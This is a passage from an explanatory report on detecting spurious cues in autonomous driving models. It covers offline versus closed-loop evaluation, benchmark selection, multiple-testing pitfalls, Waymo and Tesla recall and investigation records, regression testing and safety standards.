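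*Feature strength* also matters, since classifiers usually follow the stronger of two features that coincide in training. To measure it, an evaluator can train a model on data in which two features always occur together, then test it on cases where they conflict. The log-odds of its answers show which feature it follows and how consistently. After many such tests, the evaluator can give each feature a rating, like a chess player's. The difference between two ratings predicts the log-odds. If a neighbour's brake lights are rated 3 and a traffic light is rated 1, the difference is 2, so the odds that the model follows the brake lights are e², or about 7 to 1. The ratings apply only to the kind of model and training that produced them.

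A feature can also be a more likely cue if its meaning is related to the behaviour. In the tool-use experiment by Yang and colleagues, tags related to searching caused far more needless searches than tags related to programming. By that standard, brake lights are a more likely cue for needless braking than the colour of the road surface. But the metal token that revealed the hospital in X-ray scans had nothing to do with the meaning of pneumonia, so an evaluator who ranked cues by meaning alone would have put it near the bottom.

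### Suspects from language models

Language models can quickly suggest many possible cues, for example from descriptions of failed and successful drives. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) mentions two systems, LADDER and HiBug2, that use language or generated attributes to propose explanations for groups of errors. Its experiments test how to check proposed explanations, not how often such systems are right. The explanations may be unreliable, since Johnson and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that described slices often produced nonsense. Asking the tested agent for its reasons may be no better, because the driving models that Oh and Lee studied explained their decisions by citing objects that had little to do with those decisions.

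Researchers could test the language model's suggestions by planting cues. They would measure its hit rate on records from an agent that relies on a known cue, and its false alarm rate on records from an agent trained without that cue.

Testing a long list of cues can produce mostly false findings, even if the list includes some that affect the agent. Suppose a language model suggests 20 cues, two of which affect the agent, and each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. On average, the tests will find 1.6 real cues and 0.9 false ones. If the model suggests 200 cues and still only two are real, the tests will find 1.6 real cues and 9.9 false ones.

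### Why a suspicion needs a fresh test

Choosing the strongest pattern from many candidates also exaggerates its size. Repantis and colleagues examined the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions about long documents, using 34 properties of the questions as candidate explanations. To see what chance could produce, they randomly shuffled which questions had each property. One property stood out from the shuffled versions, with error rates that differed by 36 percentage points between questions with and without it. On questions they had set aside beforehand, the difference was only 5 points.

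They also simulated audits in which no property was related to the errors. With as many decoys as in their main test on this benchmark, their procedure selected at least one false pattern in 23.0 per cent of these audits. Checking the selected patterns on separate questions reduced that to 8.5 per cent. With a standard correction for testing many candidates, the rates were 4.6 per cent before the check and 1.4 per cent after it.

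Failing such a check does not rule out a suspected cue. In simulations where the true difference was 15 percentage points, the procedure confirmed it less than 10 per cent of the time because the samples were small.

Checking a suspected cue on separate data from the same source protects against chance patterns but not against confounding. If a car often brakes needlessly near billboards, it may do so again in the next thousand recordings because billboards stand near busy junctions, even if the billboards don't cause the braking. Comparing scenes with and without the billboard, but otherwise identical, can rule out that explanation. These pairs should be built from new scenes, because the search selected the original ones for the car's odd behaviour.

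If five suspected cues remain after a search, the evaluator can keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent by testing each at the 1 per cent level. Suppose a car brakes needlessly in 5 per cent of runs without the cue and 25 per cent with it. An 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference takes about 47 pairs of runs at the 5 per cent level and 69 at the 1 per cent level, so testing all five cues would take 690 runs.

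## Driving logs and road records

Paired scenes require a simulator or test track and an agent that testers can rerun. Driving companies have much larger records of ordinary driving, in which nobody changed anything on purpose, and regulators have records of what went wrong on public roads. These records contain cues that no engineer would have listed, but they are rarely enough to show that an agent relied on one.

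### Why holding the present speed scores well

Open-loop tests usually compare the model's path with the human driver's over the next three seconds. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and a simple model always proposes to keep the same speed and direction. If the human did the same, the error is almost zero. If the human braked at 6 metres per second squared to avoid a child, the car stopped after 8.3 metres while the proposed path continued for 30, so the error after three seconds is nearly 22 metres. But if only one frame in 1,000 is like that, these frames add about two centimetres to the average error.

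Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9 per cent of nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, consists of driving straight ahead. They trained a small network, Ego-MLP, that received only the car's speed, acceleration, heading and route command. They compared it with two well-known planners that use cameras, UniAD and VAD. The figures are averages over plans for one, two and three seconds ahead:

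| Planner | Distance from human path, metres | Collides with a road user | Crosses the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the present speed | 0.83 | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |

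A network with no view of the road did about as well as the camera-based planners on the two usual measures, distance from the human path and collisions. Without information about their own motion, those planners strayed further from that path than a rule of driving straight ahead.

Li and colleagues added the last column because the usual measures hardly penalise a path that leaves the road. On that measure, UniAD was clearly better than Ego-MLP, so the same recordings could distinguish the two once the testers scored a different behaviour. (Cars can legitimately cross some of the road edges marked in nuScenes, so the rates are useful mainly for comparison.)

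Two planners can reach the same average score in different ways, so equal scores do not prove that UniAD or VAD ignored its cameras. Li and colleagues therefore tested VAD with altered inputs. When they gave it blank images, it could no longer detect anything around it, but its plans hardly got worse. When they set its speed reading to 100 metres per second (360 kilometres an hour), its plans became wildly impractical. The blank-image result is better evidence that VAD did not rely on its cameras, because a planner that needed to see the road should have done much worse. The speed result is harder to interpret, since any sensible plan depends on speed and no car in the training data was travelling that fast.

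### Low error and bad driving

Researchers have known for years that a model's performance on recorded driving is only weakly linked to how well it actually drives. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer in CARLA while an expert program controlled the speed. They measured each model's steering error on recordings, then had it drive to a series of destinations. Among the half of the models with the lowest error, the correlation between squared error and the share of successful drives had an absolute value of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

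Two of the models had similar average errors, but one completed most of its drives and the other crashed in every one, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. Such a mistake lasts a few frames, so it barely changes the average.

Codevilla and colleagues tried two ways to improve the prediction. Changing the error formula raised the correlation to at most 0.65. Adding images from cameras that pointed 30 degrees to the left and right raised it to 0.77, because those images resemble what a car's camera records after the car has drifted off course. For anyone choosing test data, the study's most useful result is that the selection of frames mattered more than the scoring method.

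The inertia problem, in which a stopped car stays stopped, is just as hard to detect from the average error. Suppose a recording has ten frames per second and the car waits 30 seconds at a red light. The right action is to stay still in the first 299 frames and to move off in the last. A model that never moves off is right in 99.7 per cent of these frames, even though it would block the junction in real traffic.

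In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) traced this behaviour in CARLA to a spurious correlation between low speed and not accelerating. They trained the network to estimate the speed from the image as well, which encourages it to use visible signs such as a traffic light or free space ahead. They kept speed as an input because a model that sees a single image needs it to know whether to accelerate or brake. They also found that more recordings can make a model worse in unfamiliar places, because the additional hours mostly repeat the same few simple manoeuvres.

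Offline error has not predicted driving performance any better in more demanding tests. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared 82 models on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres, with heavier traffic and more kinds of infraction than in the 2018 study. In these tests, the two error formulas that did best in 2018 had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score.

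One proposed measure gives more weight to frames on which the model is unsure. The program repeats each prediction with random parts of the network switched off, measures the variance u of the answers, and multiplies the error on that frame by u^γ, where γ sets how much the uncertainty counts. The result had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure, and 0.80 when the variance came from a group of separate networks. But when a small remote-controlled car drove long outdoor routes, the plain error in steering and throttle predicted the driving score better. Like other uncertainty scores, the measure also gives little weight to frames on which a model is confidently wrong.

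Researchers often attribute the gap between a model's performance on recorded driving and in actual driving to causal confusion. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most significant factor, and *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model that relies on its own past motion amplifies any small deviation once it controls the car. Both explanations are plausible, but the gap alone does not establish them, because small errors can lead a car into unfamiliar positions even if no cue has misled it, as Spencer and colleagues argued. An evaluator who sees a large gap still needs a test that changes the suspected cue.

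### Selecting harder recordings

Benchmark designers have responded by discarding easy scenes. NAVSIM, which Dauner and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes most scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. It also simulates the proposed path for a few seconds and scores collisions and progress instead of only the distance from the human's path. On the remaining scenes, holding speed and direction scored 20.6 out of 100, a network given only the car's own motion scored 65.6, and TransFuser, which uses cameras and lidar, scored 84.0. Camera and lidar data now make a clear difference, though a network without them can still earn most of the points.

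Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, selected even more strictly for a dataset it released in 2025. The dataset contains 4,021 stretches of driving with situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of everyday driving. Human raters judged several possible paths for each stretch, so a model can score well without copying the recorded driver.

Another limitation of NAVSIM, noted by Aich and colleagues, is that its other road users do not react to the tested car, so it cannot show how errors build up or how traffic would respond. Its score predicted driving in CARLA less well than their own measure did. Some developers therefore also report results from closed-loop simulators. On one of these, Bench2Drive, the model by Huang, Qu and colleagues had a driving score of 78.08 but a mean success rate of 48.64 per cent.

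A scene can be difficult and still contain the spurious cue. NAVSIM's filter works against one known cue, the car's present motion. If a model stops because neighbouring cars stop, a red light with a queue in every lane passes the filter but does not reveal the fault. Tang and colleagues describe another fault that such a filter could miss. If other vehicles brake mostly at junctions, a model may learn to slow down at every junction and may react slowly when a car brakes elsewhere. The benchmark would need scenes with empty junctions and scenes with sudden braking on open road to expose this, whether or not those scenes are difficult.

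### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Deployed vehicles encounter situations that no benchmark designer selected. In the United States, drivers must stop and wait while a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm to let children on or off. From September 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo traced the behaviour to software released on 20 August and widely deployed in mid-September. The cars already had features to keep them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. It could now classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on to get out of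 the way.

The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo updated all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, for events between 25 September and 14 November. It knew of no related collisions.

This record shows a failure and part of its mechanism, but it does not identify a spurious cue. Waymo did not state which feature of the scene led the software to classify the car as being in the way. It may have been the car's position, the bus's angle or something else that usually accompanies a blocked bus. The fault may instead have been a rule that ranked two duties in the wrong order, with no misleading correlation involved. The fix is consistent with that explanation, because the updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over waiting for a school bus.

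A case from 12 January 2026, after the update, had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator NTSB, describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road. The car sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A simulation of the car's software alone, or one in which the assistant always answers correctly, would not have found this failure.

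Five other vehicles passed the same bus. If a recording of this scene were used as an open-loop test, with those drivers' actions as the reference, a model would lose points for waiting. When human drivers commonly break a traffic rule, the correct action in a test has to come from the rule.

In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the number of vehicles at 2,895. NHTSA said that most of the incidents had occurred after November 2025 and that it would determine their causes. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026. Both statements can be true, because a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited, and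 schools are closed for part of that period.

### Construction zones, flooded roads and one junction in Maryland

Waymo's freeway recall of July 2026 covered 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

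The stated cause is that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. To separate these possibilities, an evaluator would need to remove the other hazard and test the car again. If the car then stays out of the closed lane, it probably recognised the zone but gave it too little priority. If it still enters, the evaluator can vary the cones and signs, much as Gerstenecker and colleagues did in simulation. The record contains no such comparison, so it does not show whether the cars depended on some familiar feature that these zones lacked.

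The 13 events are not independent pieces of evidence, because every car in a fleet runs similar software and several may meet the same unusual site on the same day. The seven events of 18 May could be one test case that the fleet ran seven times.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 Waymo vehicles but describes a single event. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Detection evidently worked, so the fault lay in the response, but Waymo gave no further cause. Its interim remedy was to keep cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding. That protects passengers, but the fleet will record few new examples, so an absence of further incidents would not show that the software can now handle floods.

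The record that most suggests a spurious cue concerns Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which requires human supervision. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using the system, including running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. It counted 58 incidents, 14 crashes and 23 injuries among about 2.88 million vehicles.

Six of the crashes happened after a car entered a junction against a red light, according to NHTSA's text reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *2026 tesla model 3*. At least some of the cars had first stopped completely. Several incidents took place at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA suggested that the problem might be repeatable.

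Repetition at one junction suggests that something about the junction matters, rather than pure chance. The cars may be responding to a cue such as a green light for another lane or neighbouring cars pulling away, or their cameras may not see the traffic signal well. NHTSA does not name a feature. Tesla has since acted to address the issue at that junction. If the action applied only there, the same feature could still mislead the cars elsewhere, and researchers could no longer study it where it was easiest to observe.

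### Which failures reach the record

The school-bus case also shows that such records are incomplete. NHTSA opened its first investigation on 17 October because of a media report about one car in Atlanta. In the opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

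At that mileage, the 12 citations correspond to about one per 1.2 million miles. This figure can't be converted into a failure rate for school buses, because nobody published how many stopped buses the cars met or how often they waited correctly. It also counts only cases that led to a citation. A regulator's email to Waymo shows that Austin's school district alone had documented 19 incidents by 24 November 2025 (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

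The later reports are hard to reconcile with those 19 incidents. News coverage in November 2026 still gave 19 violations for Austin and six for Atlanta, alongside NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after November 2025. The 19 had all happened by then. If NHTSA's total includes them, there must be at least 20 later incidents, but the published figures for the two cities leave at most six.

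Some failures are much more likely to be recorded than others. The bus in the January case had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. A car that waits needlessly beside a parked bus whose lights are off annoys the people behind it, and will probably not appear in any regulator's file. Yet that car would give better evidence of a spurious cue, because it would be reacting to the bus and not to its signals.

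The records are also confounded. Waymo's November update changed how cars ranked the two duties, but it also improved their behaviour around school buses in other ways. If the violations had stopped, the record would not have shown which change was responsible. Cars may also meet more school buses in some months or cities than in others, which changes the number of violations even if the software stays the same.

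Finally, the evidence comes late. The recall came 79 days after the first known event, and NHTSA opened its query about the remedy almost a year after Waymo finished installing it. By then, an engineer who wants to reproduce an early failure needs the old software as well as the scene.

Despite these weaknesses, road records can reveal failures that other methods would probably miss. A tester listing possible misleading cues for a school bus might think of its colour or flashing lights, but few would have thought that courtesy towards buses could override the duty to stop for them.

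### From an incident to a test

To turn an incident into evidence about a cue, an evaluator has to add an intervention that did not happen on the road. The evaluator first reconstructs the scene from the car's sensor logs and any outside cameras, including the positions and movements of other road users, and then runs the software version that failed. If that version behaves correctly in the reconstruction, the scene probably lacks something that mattered, and a success by the new version would prove little.

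Once the old version fails as it did on the road, the evaluator can change one factor at a time. For the fault in Waymo's recall, useful variations might be:

| Change to the reconstructed scene | Correct action | What the result could show |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wait | Whether the reconstruction reproduces the failure |
| Move the car so that it cannot be in the bus's way | Wait | If the car now waits, its position probably mattered |
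| Keep the position, but turn the bus slightly | Wait | If the car now waits, it may have used the angle to judge the bus's intention |
| Retract the stop arm and switch off the lights | Drive on when safe | If the car still waits, it may be reacting to the bus itself |

The last variation prevents an overly cautious fix from passing. For the January case, the evaluator would also vary the remote assistant's answer to check whether a car that can see an extended stop arm should accept a "no".

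The scenes can then become *regression tests*, which engineers run on every new version to check that what used to work still does. The school-bus fault was a regression. According to Waymo, the features that made cars yield to priority vehicles predated the fault, which appeared only when a change to another part of the software altered their effect. An engineer working on predictions might not think to test school buses, so it is sensible to run a fixed set of scenes automatically.

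A regression test loses value if engineers adjust the software until it passes that exact scene. To guard against this, they can hold back some variations, with different streets, buses and weather, for the final check. A collection built from incidents also has the same gaps as the records. It will contain many cars that failed to stop and few that stopped for no reason, so testers still have to construct scenes in which the car should not stop.

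### Standards and approval rules

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design cannot cope with a situation. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to test the known hazardous scenarios and show that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low, for instance with long test drives and monitoring after release. In the standard, a *triggering condition* is one that sets off hazardous behaviour. Spurious cues, glare and heavy rain can all be triggering conditions, so the developer has to work out which kind of problem is involved.

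The ISO 3450x series helps developers describe and select scenarios. ISO 34502 provides a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation and groups difficulties into perception, traffic and vehicle control. ISO 34503 covers how to describe operating conditions, such as road types and weather, and ISO 34504 covers how to sort scenarios into categories. Describing scenarios systematically makes it easier to notice that a pool has no stopped school buses, or that every stopped school bus in it has its stop arm out, but it does not help with features that nobody thought to describe.

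Approval rules combine prescribed scenarios with a review of the manufacturer's own safety work. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping. Its tests include another vehicle cutting in, and the system should avoid collisions that a competent and careful human driver would avoid. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 sets out traffic scenarios for fully automated vehicles. It also requires manufacturers to identify other scenarios relevant to where the vehicle will operate and to report safety problems in service. The United States has no comparable approval step. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes when it finds a defect, as it did with the school buses.

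None of these rules specifically requires a manufacturer to test a suspected cue separately from the cause. A manufacturer could satisfy a demand for varied scenarios by testing thousands of red lights in rain, fog and darkness, even if the neighbouring car braked in every test.
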